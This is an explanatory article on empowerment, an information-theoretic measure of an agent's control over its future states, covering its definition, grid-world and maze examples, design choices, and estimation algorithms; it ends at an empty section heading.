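# Empowerment: keeping control over the future when the goal is not yet known

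## What empowerment measures

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much control an agent has over what it will later perceive. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a robot or a program in a simulated world. Empowerment is the channel capacity from the agent's actions to its later states or sensor readings, given its current state, and is measured in bits. It is zero if the agent's actions make no perceptible difference, and one bit if the agent can reliably bring about either of two outcomes it can tell apart. Each doubling of the number of such outcomes adds another bit.

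*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced empowerment as something an agent could prefer to have more of when nobody has given it a task. Researchers in artificial life, robotics and machine learning have used it since, often as a motive for agents that would otherwise have none. Every agent has some amount of empowerment in every state, but only some agents act to increase it.

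### An agent without a task

Designers usually make a system adapt its behaviour by writing a utility function, a rule that scores each situation so that the system can prefer some to others. A cleaning robot's utility function might give a floor a higher score the less dirt is left on it. Klyubin and colleagues objected that such functions are specific to one system and one task, so the designer has to work out new scores whenever either changes.

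Klyubin and colleagues asked how nature deals with the same problem. Part of the answer is homeostasis: an organism keeps certain variables, such as body temperature and blood sugar, within bounds, and uses any drift as a signal for which way to act. The mechanism is general, but the right variables had to evolve for each group of organisms. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a function that would be universal, with the same form for any body in any environment, and local, so that an agent could work it out without knowing the whole world or remembering a very long past.

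*Empowerment*, a companion paper of the same year by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, approached the question through quantities that benefit particular creatures: the concentration of sugar around a bacterium, the social rank of a chimpanzee, and the money in a person's bank account. These have nothing physical in common, but more of each means more options. A well-fed bacterium lives longer and can reach more places, a high-ranking chimpanzee has a wider choice of mates, and a rich person can do more things. The paper also gave the example of the board game Othello, where strategy improved when players discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, and learned to prefer positions with more of it, other things being equal.

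Counting the available actions does not work outside a board game, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. It can also be unclear whether two results count as different. Turning a page with the left hand or the right leaves the same page showing, but the two feel different to the reader. Klyubin and colleagues count only differences that the agent itself can perceive. They took this approach from the psychologist James Gibson, who described an animal's surroundings in terms of what the animal can perceive and do there. If a patient can make a certain neuron fire at will but never perceives any effect, that ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can see the neuron fire.

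### Mutual information and channel capacity

At each time step the world is in some *state*, and the agent chooses an *action*. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state for each combination of state and action. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, and a *reward* is a number attached to states or actions that the agent tries to accumulate. Calculating empowerment requires the states, the actions and the transition probabilities. It does not require a reward or knowledge of the agent's policy.

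The rest comes from the theory that Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, developed for telegraphs and telephones. A sender transmits a signal X, and a receiver gets a signal Y, which noise may have altered on the way. The channel between them is a table of probabilities p(y|x), the chance of receiving y when the sender transmitted x. Entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures the receiver's uncertainty about Y beforehand. Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), measures the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. The difference between them is the *mutual information*:

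I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

This is how many bits one variable tells about the other, on average.

An agent has two buttons, one meant to switch a lamp on and one meant to switch it off, and it presses each half the time. If the buttons work, there is one bit of uncertainty about the lamp's state before one knows which button was pressed and none afterwards, so the mutual information between button and lamp is one bit. If the wires are cut and the lamp stays dark, the mutual information is zero because the lamp's state was never uncertain. It is also zero if the lamp flickers on and off at random, because knowing the button doesn't reduce the uncertainty. If each button does the opposite of what it should one time in ten, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If both always do the opposite, it is one bit again, because the agent still controls the lamp perfectly with the labels swapped.

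Now let the buttons work, but let the agent press "on" nine times out of ten. The mutual information falls to 0.47 bits, although nothing has happened to the lamp or the wiring. To get a number that does not depend on the agent's habits, one takes the *channel capacity*, the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

For the working buttons, the channel capacity is one bit, whichever button the agent tends to press. Klyubin and colleagues point out that capacity depends only on the channel p(y|x), while mutual information also depends on the input distribution p(x).

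Capacity also differs from mutual information in being causal. Mutual information is symmetric: knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y exactly as much as knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X, so it doesn't show whether either affects the other. If someone opens an umbrella whenever it rains, the mutual information between umbrella and weather is high, even though opening the umbrella has no influence on the weather. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the first years of this research, therefore require that the probabilities p(y|x) come from intervention, which means setting the action independently of everything else and observing what follows. In the example, this would mean opening the umbrella on randomly chosen days.

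### The n-step definition

Empowerment treats the environment as the channel. The sender is the agent choosing its actions, and the receiver is the same agent reading its sensors some time later. Starting from a state s, let A₁, …, Aₙ be the next n actions and let Sₙ be the state after n steps, or as much of that state as the agent's sensors report. The *n-step empowerment* of s is

E(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ), starting from s

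The horizon n is the number of steps ahead at which the future state is read. To calculate E(s), one lists every sequence of n actions, uses the transition probabilities to find the chance of each end state under each sequence, and then searches for the distribution over sequences that maximizes the mutual information. An iterative algorithm published by Richard Blahut in 1972 does the search. Repeating the calculation for every state shows where the agent has more or less control.

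In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to exactly one end state, so H(Sₙ|A₁, …, Aₙ) is zero and only the entropy of the end state remains. That entropy is largest when every reachable end state is equally likely. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, with each state counted once even if several sequences lead to it.

In a deterministic world, three bits of empowerment mean that the agent can pick any one of eight outcomes and get it. Noise makes the outcomes of different action sequences overlap, so three bits no longer guarantee this on a single attempt. Capacity in Shannon's theory describes what a sender can achieve over many transmissions. At any rate below capacity, the sender can make errors as rare as desired by using long enough messages. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and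 Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies the same interpretation to empowerment, as a statement about coding over repeated uses.

Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment measures what an agent could do rather than what it does. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that is left, its body. Two people standing in the same doorway, with the same bodies and senses, have the same empowerment even if one of them never moves. An agent that seeks empowerment also does not have to follow the distribution of actions that achieves the maximum. For example, a simple agent described in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) works out the empowerment of each state it could be in next and takes the action that leads to the highest.

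The 2005 definition assumes that the agent fixes its n actions in advance. Later versions let it react as it goes, or replace the capacity with the mutual information under the policies it actually uses. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still starts from the original form, the capacity between a sequence of actions fixed in advance and the resulting future state.

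### The grid world and the box

Klyubin and colleagues first applied the definition to an infinite square grid. The agent occupies one cell and can step in any of four directions or stay where it is. Every step succeeds, and the sensor reports the agent's exact position. The n-step empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach in n steps.

Four cells lie one step from the start, eight lie two steps away, and in general 4k cells lie k steps away. Because the agent can wait, it can end on any cell within n steps, which makes 1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. Empowerment is log₂(2n² + 2n + 1), or log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits for one step, log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits for two and log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits for five. It is the same everywhere on an empty grid because every cell has the same surroundings.

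The two-step case shows the effect of the maximisation. The agent can choose among 25 two-step sequences, but they end on only 13 different cells. Five sequences lead back to the start (waiting twice, or stepping out in any direction and returning), while only one leads to the cell two steps north. If the agent chose all 25 sequences with equal probability, it would end at the start more often than on any other cell, and the mutual information between its actions and its final position would be 3.54 bits. Choosing sequences so that all 13 cells are equally likely raises this to 3.70 bits, which is the capacity.

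The paper then puts a box on one cell and calculates five-step empowerment around it in four variants. The box is either fixed or pushable, and the sensor either reports the box's position or does not.

| | Agent does not perceive the box | Agent perceives the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Pushable box | 5.93 bits everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

An agent that walks into the fixed box stays where it was, so the box blocks some paths and lowers empowerment nearby. Empowerment is lowest right beside the box, at 5.86 bits, because the agent can reach only 58 cells instead of 61. It loses the cell the box occupies and the two farthest cells in the line behind it, which are out of reach because going around the box takes two extra steps. Empowerment is the same whether or not the sensor reports the box's position, because the agent cannot change that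 position.

When the agent walks into the box, it pushes the box one cell forward. The agent can still end on only 61 cells, but if it perceives the box, an end state is now a pair of positions, its own and the box's. If the box is immediately to the east, the agent can wait for five steps, or it can step east, step back and wait for three. It finishes on the same cell either way, but the second sequence moves the box. Near the box, such differences raise empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, equivalent to about 220 distinguishable end states.

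If the agent cannot perceive the pushable box, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere on the map, the same as if there were no box. The box never obstructs the agent, so the agent's position carries no information about it. Salge and colleagues point out that perceiving the box only lets the agent distinguish states of the world that it could already produce.

For Klyubin and colleagues, the important comparison was between the fixed and the pushable box with the same sensor. An agent has more empowerment the nearer it is to a pushable box, and less near a fixed one. This reversal required no special rule about boxes, since the only change was in how the world responds to a push. The comparison between the two sensors matters just as much for anyone who wants to use the measure. The designers chose the sensor, and their choice determined whether the pushable box increased empowerment at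 all.

### The maze

The second experiment used a maze of 10 by 10 cells with walls between some of them. As before, the sensor reported the agent's position, and empowerment was the logarithm of the number of cells the agent could reach. At one step, empowerment ranged from 1 bit to 2.32 bits, depending only on the walls directly around the agent. At five steps, it ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, meaning the agent could reach 11 cells from the most cramped spots and 46 from the most open. At ten steps, the agent could reach 85 of the 100 cells from the best-placed starting points.

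Klyubin and colleagues compared the ten-step values with the average length of the shortest path from a cell to every other cell. This is a more familiar measure of a good location, since someone who may have to go anywhere in the maze would want to start where the average is low. They found that empowerment falls, roughly, as average distance rises. Average distance depends on the whole maze, while n-step empowerment depends only on what lies within n steps, so in this case a local calculation gave a fair indication of a global property. This evidence comes from a single maze, and ten steps already covered much of it. Salge and colleagues add that the relation cannot hold in general, because the surroundings may change completely just beyond n steps.

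The authors expected the two measures to diverge if a predator were put into the maze. A central cell keeps its short average distance to the others even when a predator is sitting next to it. To include the danger in empowerment, they suggested treating all of a dead agent's actions as having the same effect. Only one outcome is then possible, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 1, which is zero. This convention also lowers the empowerment of a living agent in a dangerous place, because all the action sequences that get it killed lead to the same result and count as one. Salge and colleagues later treated zero empowerment as equivalent to death, and concluded that an agent maximising its empowerment has a natural drive to avoid dying. This drive needs no separate reward for survival, but it depends on the assumption that a dead agent controls nothing.

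### "Keep your options open"

Both 2005 papers sum up maximising empowerment in the slogan "everything else being equal, keep your options open", from which the 2008 paper took its title. The 2008 paper also claims that a highly empowered state is a good starting point for pursuing a goal that has not yet appeared.

Klyubin and colleagues' central hypothesis was biological. They proposed that there is a local and universal utility function, the same in form for every species, that helps individuals survive by giving them immediate feedback on whether their situation is getting better or worse. Empowerment was their candidate for this function. The standard explanation of how animals behave sensibly in a world where one wrong action can kill is that evolution has biased each species towards some actions and away from others. Klyubin and colleagues doubted that this could be enough, because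 populations are finite and often small, and death is a sparse form of feedback that arrives too late for the individual. The utility function they proposed would also speed up evolution by smoothing the fitness landscape, which pictures reproductive success as height over the range of possible organisms. On a smooth landscape, small improvements lead uphill step by step.

The hypothesis applied to bodies as well as behaviour. If sensors use up resources, an animal living in total darkness gains empowerment per unit of resources by losing its eyes, unless it can produce a flash that those eyes can see. To illustrate the idea, Klyubin and colleagues simulated an agent on a grid with a signal source at the centre and let an evolutionary algorithm design its sensor. A sensor's fitness was the agent's four-step empowerment minus a very small penalty for each detection point. Near the source,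 the algorithm produced clusters of detection points that registered the agent's rough position relative to the source. Far from the source, it produced arcs that registered only the direction. Klyubin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2008 at every distance from 0 to 20 cells, and the sensors changed from clusters to arcs at about 12 cells.

In the 2008 version of the hypothesis, evolution may produce organisms that behave approximately as if they maximised empowerment. The hypothesis does not assume that they calculate a channel capacity. Over time, evolution may also condense this tendency into simpler drives such as hunger, pain avoidance and temperature regulation.

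## Choices in the definition that change what it recommends

To calculate empowerment, one has to choose how many steps to look ahead, whether the agent may react to what happens along the way, whether to include everything it could do or only what it knows how to do, and which parts of the world count as its future. Measures based on different choices can rank the same two states in opposite orders.

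### The horizon

Suppose an agent in a corridor of nine cells can move one cell either way at each step, or wait. With a horizon of one step, each of the seven interior cells has an empowerment of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, and each end cell has 1 bit. With a horizon of four steps, the agent can reach all nine cells from the middle but only five from either end, so empowerment rises from 2.32 bits at the ends to 3.17 bits in the middle. With eight steps, it can reach every cell from any starting point, so empowerment is 3.17 bits everywhere and an agent that seeks empowerment has no reason to prefer one cell to another.

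A short horizon has the opposite fault. Suppose the east end of the corridor opens into a large hall. With a horizon of four steps, an agent in the middle can get no further than the last cell of the corridor, so its empowerment is the same as if a wall closed off the hall. Moving one cell east does not raise its empowerment, so the agent has no reason to head for the hall.

In any deterministic world where the agent can get from any state to any other and wait there, empowerment is the same in every state once the horizon is long enough. But if the corridor has a pit that the agent cannot climb out of, empowerment at the bottom is zero at any horizon. A very long horizon therefore removes most differences in empowerment between states, except those caused by irreversible moves.

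In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) define empowerment using the state at a random time instead of after a fixed number of steps. At each step, starting with the present one, the wait ends with probability 1 − γ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The average wait is one step for γ = 0.5 and 19 steps for γ = 0.95. They calculated empowerment on grids of 8 by 8 cells with internal walls and a narrow opening. In one layout, empowerment was highest in the middle of each half of the grid for γ = 0.5 and at the opening for γ = 0.95, so the choice of γ would change where an agent seeking empowerment settles.

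The horizon can also be split into three durations. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, set separately how long the agent acts, how long it then waits, and how long a stretch of later states counts as the outcome. A gardener's choice of seeds makes almost no difference by the next day, so it adds to empowerment only if the wait is long enough for plants to come up.

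### Reacting on the way

Klyubin and colleagues' original formula is open-loop, meaning the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. This matters when random events occur between the first action and the last. For example, suppose a corridor has a north lane and a south lane. On the first step, a gust of wind blows the agent into either lane with equal probability. On the second step, the agent can stay in its lane or cross to the other, and the outcome is the lane it ends in.

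An open-loop agent has to choose between "keep" and "cross" before the gust. Either choice leaves it in each lane half the time, so its empowerment is zero. A closed-loop agent acts after seeing where the wind has put it. The policies "end up north" and "end up south" both always succeed, so its empowerment is one bit.

A second corridor has no wind but a slippery last step, where the agent picks a lane and slides into the wrong one 10% of the time. Its empowerment is 0.53 bits under both definitions because the agent has no time left to correct a slip. The slippery corridor therefore ranks above the windy one under open-loop empowerment but below it under closed-loop empowerment.

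Letting the agent react creates a difficulty for the mathematics. If a lamp flickers at random and the agent presses "on" whenever it has just seen the lamp lit, its actions carry a lot of information about the lamp, but only because the lamp influences the agent. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, take over a solution from Philippe Capdepuy's doctoral thesis of 2011, which replaces mutual information with *directed information*:

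I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

Oᵢ is the observation that follows action Aᵢ. Each term is the information that the actions so far give about Oᵢ, beyond what the earlier observations give. For the agent that copies the lamp, every term is zero.

Ji and colleagues avoid the difficulty in another way. Their agent starts by drawing a code z that selects a skill, which is a policy the agent follows to the end. The skill reacts to events, but the agent draws the code before any of them, so ordinary mutual information between the code and the future state measures only the agent's influence.

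### What an agent could do and what it does

A locked room has a keypad, and each of four codes opens a different door. Within the horizon, an agent can leave by any door or stay, so there are five possible outcomes and the capacity is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. This capacity is the room's *potential empowerment*. It is the same for an expert who knows all four codes and a novice who knows one, because the maximisation includes key presses the novice would never find.

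*Effective empowerment* is the mutual information between behaviour and future states under the policies the agent actually uses. The expert's effective empowerment can reach the full 2.32 bits. The novice can leave by one door or stay, and so has at most 1 bit. The room next door has two unlocked doors, which give anybody three outcomes and 1.58 bits. Potential empowerment is higher in the keypad room for both people, but the novice has more effective empowerment in the unlocked room.

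Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same distinction for single actions and calls the quantity under the current policy "on-policy empowerment". Belikov notes that a policy can be trained both to use more of the capacity in its current state and to visit states where the capacity is higher.

These two aims can conflict. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. If the robot is rewarded for potential empowerment, it climbs to the top, where every route down is open. The skills that maximise effective empowerment from the top each follow a different route down, so the robot leaves the position that made those skills possible.

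How often the agent uses each skill also affects the result. In an example from Ji and colleagues, one skill always leads to outcome B and the other leads to A or B with equal probability. Using both equally often gives 0.311 bits. Using the unreliable one only 40 per cent of the time gives 0.322 bits, which is the capacity, or maximum, for this pair. They prove that drawing a code uniformly from a continuous range avoids this loss, because the policy can assign more of the range to one behaviour than to another.

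### Which variables count as the future

The box experiment in the previous section showed that adding one variable to the sensor can reverse the effect of a nearby object. The choice of sensor variables can also make trivial control look valuable. Suppose a control room has ten lamps, each with its own switch, and a hall has sixteen exits, each leading to a different room. Within the horizon, an agent in the control room can set all the lamps as it likes but cannot leave, and an agent in the hall can go through one exit. If the sensor includes the lamps, the control room has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes, or 10 bits of empowerment, compared with 4 bits for the hall. If the sensor includes only the agent's location, the control room has 0 bits and the hall still has 4.

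An agent that counted every variable might therefore stay next to a panel of switches indefinitely. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by restricting which variables count. In the survival game Crafter, for example, it counts only the agent's inventory, so a skill for damaging the agent's own health earns nothing.

When variables are continuous, empowerment also depends on the sensor's resolution. If an agent can place an object anywhere on a one-metre rail and its sensor reads to the nearest centimetre, the agent has about 100 distinguishable outcomes, or 6.6 bits of empowerment. Reading to the nearest millimetre raises this to about 10 bits, and to the nearest micrometre, about 20. With a perfect sensor and no noise, empowerment is infinite on both a one-metre rail and a ten-centimetre rail, so the measure cannot distinguish between them.

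Calculations in continuous worlds therefore need some limit on precision. Tiomkin and colleagues assume that actions are weak, that their total power P is fixed, and that the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a normal distribution. In bits, the capacity is then

C = max ½ Σ log₂(1 + ρᵢσᵢ), with Σ σᵢ = P

The index i runs over independent directions in which the agent can push the state. The state's response in direction i has strength ρᵢ, and σᵢ is the power the agent spends on that direction. A direction contributes one bit when ρᵢσᵢ = 3 and two bits when ρᵢσᵢ = 15. Empowerment is now finite and highest where small pushes have large effects. It also depends on the assumed noise and power, so assuming very little noise in a trivial variable again makes that variable contribute a lot.

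### Empowerment as a radius

Researchers had long noticed that highly empowered states tend to be central ones, as in Klyubin and colleagues' maze. Ji and colleagues made this observation precise, including for noisy and continuous worlds. They assume that the agent sees the full state and uses closed-loop skills, and that its future state is measured at the random time described above.

From a given starting state, each policy produces a probability distribution over where the agent will be at the time of reading. Some distributions are possible from that state and others are not. In a world with finitely many states, the possible ones form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) had already described empowerment as the size of this shape. Ji and colleagues show that potential empowerment is its radius:

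E(s) = min over q of max over p of D(p‖q)

Here p ranges over the distributions the agent can produce from s, and q is a central distribution chosen to minimise the distance to the farthest p. Distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), which is zero if the two distributions agree and grows as p puts more weight on outcomes that are unlikely under q. If an agent can reliably reach any of eight rooms, the centre is the uniform distribution over the rooms, and a distribution that puts all its probability on one room is log₂ 8 = 3 bits from it. The best skills are always at corners of the polytope.

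How central a state is in this sense depends on more than the agent's position on the map. In one simulation, an agent started at the bottom of a corridor in a 5 by 5 grid, and a key at the top gave access to the cells on either side. The policy that maximised potential empowerment went up to fetch the key and then returned to the middle. Being there without the key was a much less central state.

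For discrete states, the paper also expresses empowerment in terms of time. Suppose an agent keeps restarting from the same state until it reaches a particular target. It can either pick a random skill on each attempt or stick with one that suits the target. Empowerment is the average difference between the logarithms of the expected number of attempts under the two methods. With eight equally likely rooms, random skills need eight attempts on average and the right skill needs one, so the difference is again 3 bits. This explains why empowerment is high at doorways, where the choice of skill greatly affects how soon the agent reaches either side.

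Ji and colleagues then prove a connection with reward. The agent has a set of skills from a given state, and afterwards someone reveals a reward for every state. The rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance for each state. The agent picks the skill with the highest average reward. Its expected result J satisfies

J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

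where I is the mutual information between skills and future states, in natural-logarithm units. In their scaling, where the variance equals the number of states, each bit guarantees about a third of a unit of reward. J is not the expected optimal value, the best return attainable from the state averaged over tasks, since the agent can only choose among skills it already has.

The result is only a minimum, so it does not show that the state with more empowerment is better. In the paper's counterexample, one state lets the agent reach either of two targets without fail, which gives 1 bit. Another lets it aim at any of three targets, but it hits the chosen one only 23 times in 30 and each of the others 7 times in 60, which gives 0.57 bits. J is 0.80 for the first state and 0.95 for the second. Part of this gap comes from the scaling, which gives rewards a larger variance where there are more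 targets. With unit variance, the values are 0.56 and 0.55, and the order reverses. The general point still holds, because raising the hit rate to 80 per cent raises the second state's value to 0.59, above the first state's 0.56, while its empowerment is still only 0.66 bits.

In a continuous world, high empowerment doesn't guarantee useful control. Infinitely many distinguishable outcomes can fit into a ball of radius ε, but if the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, no two of these outcomes differ in reward by more than 2ε. For example, an agent that can place a cup with unlimited precision, but only within one square millimetre, has infinite empowerment and almost no influence on anything a person might want done with the cup.

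The guarantee also fails when the rewards do not treat all states alike. Ji and colleagues construct a world where an agent can choose among K outcomes, but the rewards depend only on things its choice doesn't affect. Its empowerment grows without limit as K grows, but its expected gain from choosing is zero. The agent in the control room is in this position if all its future tasks concern the rooms beyond the hall.

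### Variety minus unpredictability

The formula from the previous section, with a future state S and actions A, separates empowerment from several ideas that resemble it:

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

The first term measures the variety of outcomes, and the second measures how unpredictable they remain once the actions are known. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, calls the two aspects variety and controllability. Outcomes have to differ because of what the agent did. Comparing a lamp that has two working buttons with a die that rolls whichever of two buttons the agent presses shows how other measures differ from this one.

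| | Lamp | Die |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable outcomes | 2 | 6 |
| Outcome entropy, both buttons used equally | 1 bit | 2.58 bits |
| Prediction error after long practice | None | Persists |
| Information left to gain after long practice | None | None |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Counting reachable states ignores the second term. The die has three times as many outcomes as the lamp, but the agent cannot choose any of them. Maximising outcome entropy has the same problem, because it counts variety regardless of what causes it.

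Some entropy-based motives reward unpredictability directly. Kiefer describes the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for the entropy of its own actions and for the entropy of the next state given its action. Empowerment subtracts this second entropy. The maximum occupancy principle also discourages dying, because a dead agent's paths do not vary, but it may lead an agent to value rolling a die simply because the result is unpredictable.

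An agent can also maximise entropy by spreading its visits evenly over the whole world. Belikov notes that an agent can score highly on empowerment while staying in a small area, as long as it can switch between many states there. An agent rewarded for even coverage would have to leave that area to visit the rest of the world.

Curiosity rewards depend on what the agent has yet to learn. Some versions reward prediction error, so rolling a fair die keeps producing reward. Others reward information gain, which stops once the agent knows that the die is fair. Under both, a lamp with a switch stops producing reward once the agent has learned how it works, but it still provides one bit of empowerment however often the agent has used it.

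Causal entropic forces, which Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed in 2013, push a system towards states with a wide variety of possible future paths. This is close to "keep your options open", except that random drift can also produce varied paths. Tiomkin and colleagues stress that empowerment counts only the diversity that the agent can actively generate. In their framework, they recover a "kicked" variant of causal entropic forces that adds this link to control by letting the agent act once at the start and treating the whole path afterwards as the outcome.

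*Plasticity* measures how much an agent's observations influence its actions, the reverse of empowerment. Abel and colleagues define it as the directed information from observations to actions, maximised over the environments under consideration. An agent that always does the same thing has zero plasticity. Agent and environment both turn a history of signals into a next signal, so one can swap their roles, and they prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker and each is the other's environment, Bob's plasticity is Alice's empowerment.

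Abel and colleagues illustrate the difference between plasticity and empowerment with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely. In the rooms between, the lever is more likely to work the closer the room is to that second end. The mouse has the most to respond to at the first end and the most control at the second. Abel and colleagues prove that, for a particular agent and environment, empowerment and plasticity over the same stretches of time cannot add up to more than the smaller of the two signal streams can carry. An agent therefore can't have the maximum of both at once, although it can alternate between watching and acting.

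### The goals behind the choices

The formula is as universal as Klyubin and colleagues wanted. Its users don't have to specify which outcomes are good, but they must specify which outcomes count as different, and when. Leaving the lamps out of the outcomes is sensible for an agent that will have to go to other rooms, but a mistake for one that will have to send signals. Similarly, a horizon of four steps suits tasks the agent has to finish in four steps.

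An animal's sensors determine part of the answer to this question, and Klyubin and colleagues hypothesize that evolution shaped those sensors around what was worth perceiving and controlling. For a machine, the designer has to decide. This assumption is explicit in the reward theorem, whose guarantee holds for goals spread evenly over a particular list of states that someone has to write. Empowerment therefore doesn't depend on any single task, but it does depend on a rough idea of what kinds of tasks to expect.

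## How agents estimate and maximise empowerment, and what they then do

An agent that seeks empowerment has to solve two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is to find the capacity at a single state, which means searching over everything the agent could do from there. The outer problem is to find a policy that leads to states with high capacity. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and here the reward is the empowerment of each state it visits. Computing each reward means solving the inner problem, so an agent that visits a million different states has to run a million searches. For a long time, researchers could do this only in very small worlds.

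### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

The standard method for the inner problem is Blahut's algorithm of 1972, which Suguru Arimoto published in the same year. It starts from any distribution over the actions and repeatedly moves probability towards those whose outcomes stand out from the average:

1. Choose a starting distribution p(a), for example with all actions equally likely.
2. Calculate the overall chance of each outcome, p(s′) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a).
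3. For each action, calculate the divergence D(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)], which measures how much its outcomes differ from the overall mixture.
4. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power D(a), rescale the results so that they add up to one, and go back to step 2.

In the channel from the previous section, one action always leads to outcome B and the other leads to A or B with equal probability. If the agent uses both equally often, A occurs 25% of the time and B 75%. The reliable action has a divergence of log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits, and the unreliable one has ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) = 0.208 bits. Step 4 multiplies their probabilities by 1.333 and 1.155. After rescaling, the unreliable action's probability falls from 50% to 46.4%.

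| Updates | Share of unreliable action | D, reliable action | D, unreliable action | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 46.4% | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 44.1% | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 42.6% | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 |
| Limit | 40.0% | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The mutual information is the average of the two divergences, weighted by how often the agent uses each action. The capacity always lies between this average and the larger divergence, so before the first update it is already known to be between 0.311 and 0.415 bits. The user can stop updating when the gap between these bounds is small enough. As the updates continue, the two actions approach the same distance from the overall mixture, which is the radius described in the previous section.

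In a deterministic world, one update from equal probabilities is enough to reach the final weights. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that each action sequence then gets a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of sequences that lead to the same end state. On Klyubin and colleagues' empty grid, five two-step sequences return to the start, so each gets a fifth of the weight of the only one that leads two cells north.

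*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) calculated empowerment for a standard test problem in which a taxi carries a passenger between marked places on a noisy 5 by 5 grid. The problem has 500 states and six actions, so a horizon of three steps gives only 216 action sequences to consider. Empowerment was generally high in the centre and low in the corners. It also rose around the waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, around the destination. These are the subgoals of the taxi's usual task, although the calculation included no reward for carrying anyone. Part of the rise at the destination occurs because the simulation moves the taxi to the centre after each delivery, which gives it an extra way to change its position.

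The method becomes unusable for large worlds and long action sequences, because it needs the probability of every outcome under every sequence. Five actions give 3,125 sequences of five steps, but about 30 billion sequences of fifteen. The number of states can grow even faster. A state consisting of a 20-by-20-pixel black-and-white image has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible values, more than 10¹²⁰. The agent must also know the transition probabilities in advance, and a continuous world has no finite table of outcomes. Jung and colleagues handled continuous states by random sampling and unknown transitions by learning a model of them, but the number of action sequences still grew exponentially with the horizon.

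### Guessing the actions from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende avoided the table by training a neural network to guess what the agent had done. Mutual information is symmetric, so empowerment can also start from uncertainty about the actions:

I(A;S′) = H(A) − H(A|S′)

Calculating the second term exactly requires the true probability of each action sequence given the outcome. Mohamed and Rezende replaced it with the guess of a *decoder*, q(a|s,s′), which sees the starting state and the end state. Imperfect guesses can only make the actions look more uncertain than they are, so the result is a lower bound:

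I(A;S′) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(a|s,s′)

In the channel with the unreliable action, the best distribution uses that action 40% of the time, and the action entropy H(A) is 0.971 bits. A perfect decoder assigns the unreliable action a probability of 1 after outcome A and 1/4 after outcome B. The bound is then 0.322 bits, the full capacity. A worse decoder that assigns both actions equal probability after B gives a bound of only 0.171 bits. Training improves the decoder and raises the bound towards the true value.

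The agent can estimate the average from its own experience, without knowing the transition probabilities. The method alternates between training the decoder and shifting the agent's imagined actions towards sequences that the decoder can identify. Another network learns to output the estimated empowerment of a state directly. For the outer problem, Mohamed and Rezende used a simple rule in which the agent takes the action with the highest expected empowerment one step later.

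They first tested the method in rooms with at most 400 states, where the exact calculation was still possible. The network took images of 20 by 20 pixels as input. Its estimates, like the exact values, peaked in the middle of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors between two rooms. They then used worlds too complex for the exact method. In a maze filling with lava, the agent walled off a corridor and stayed behind the wall. In a world where a key opened a door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door. These agents looked only five steps ahead and estimated open-loop empowerment.

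### Skills in place of action sequences

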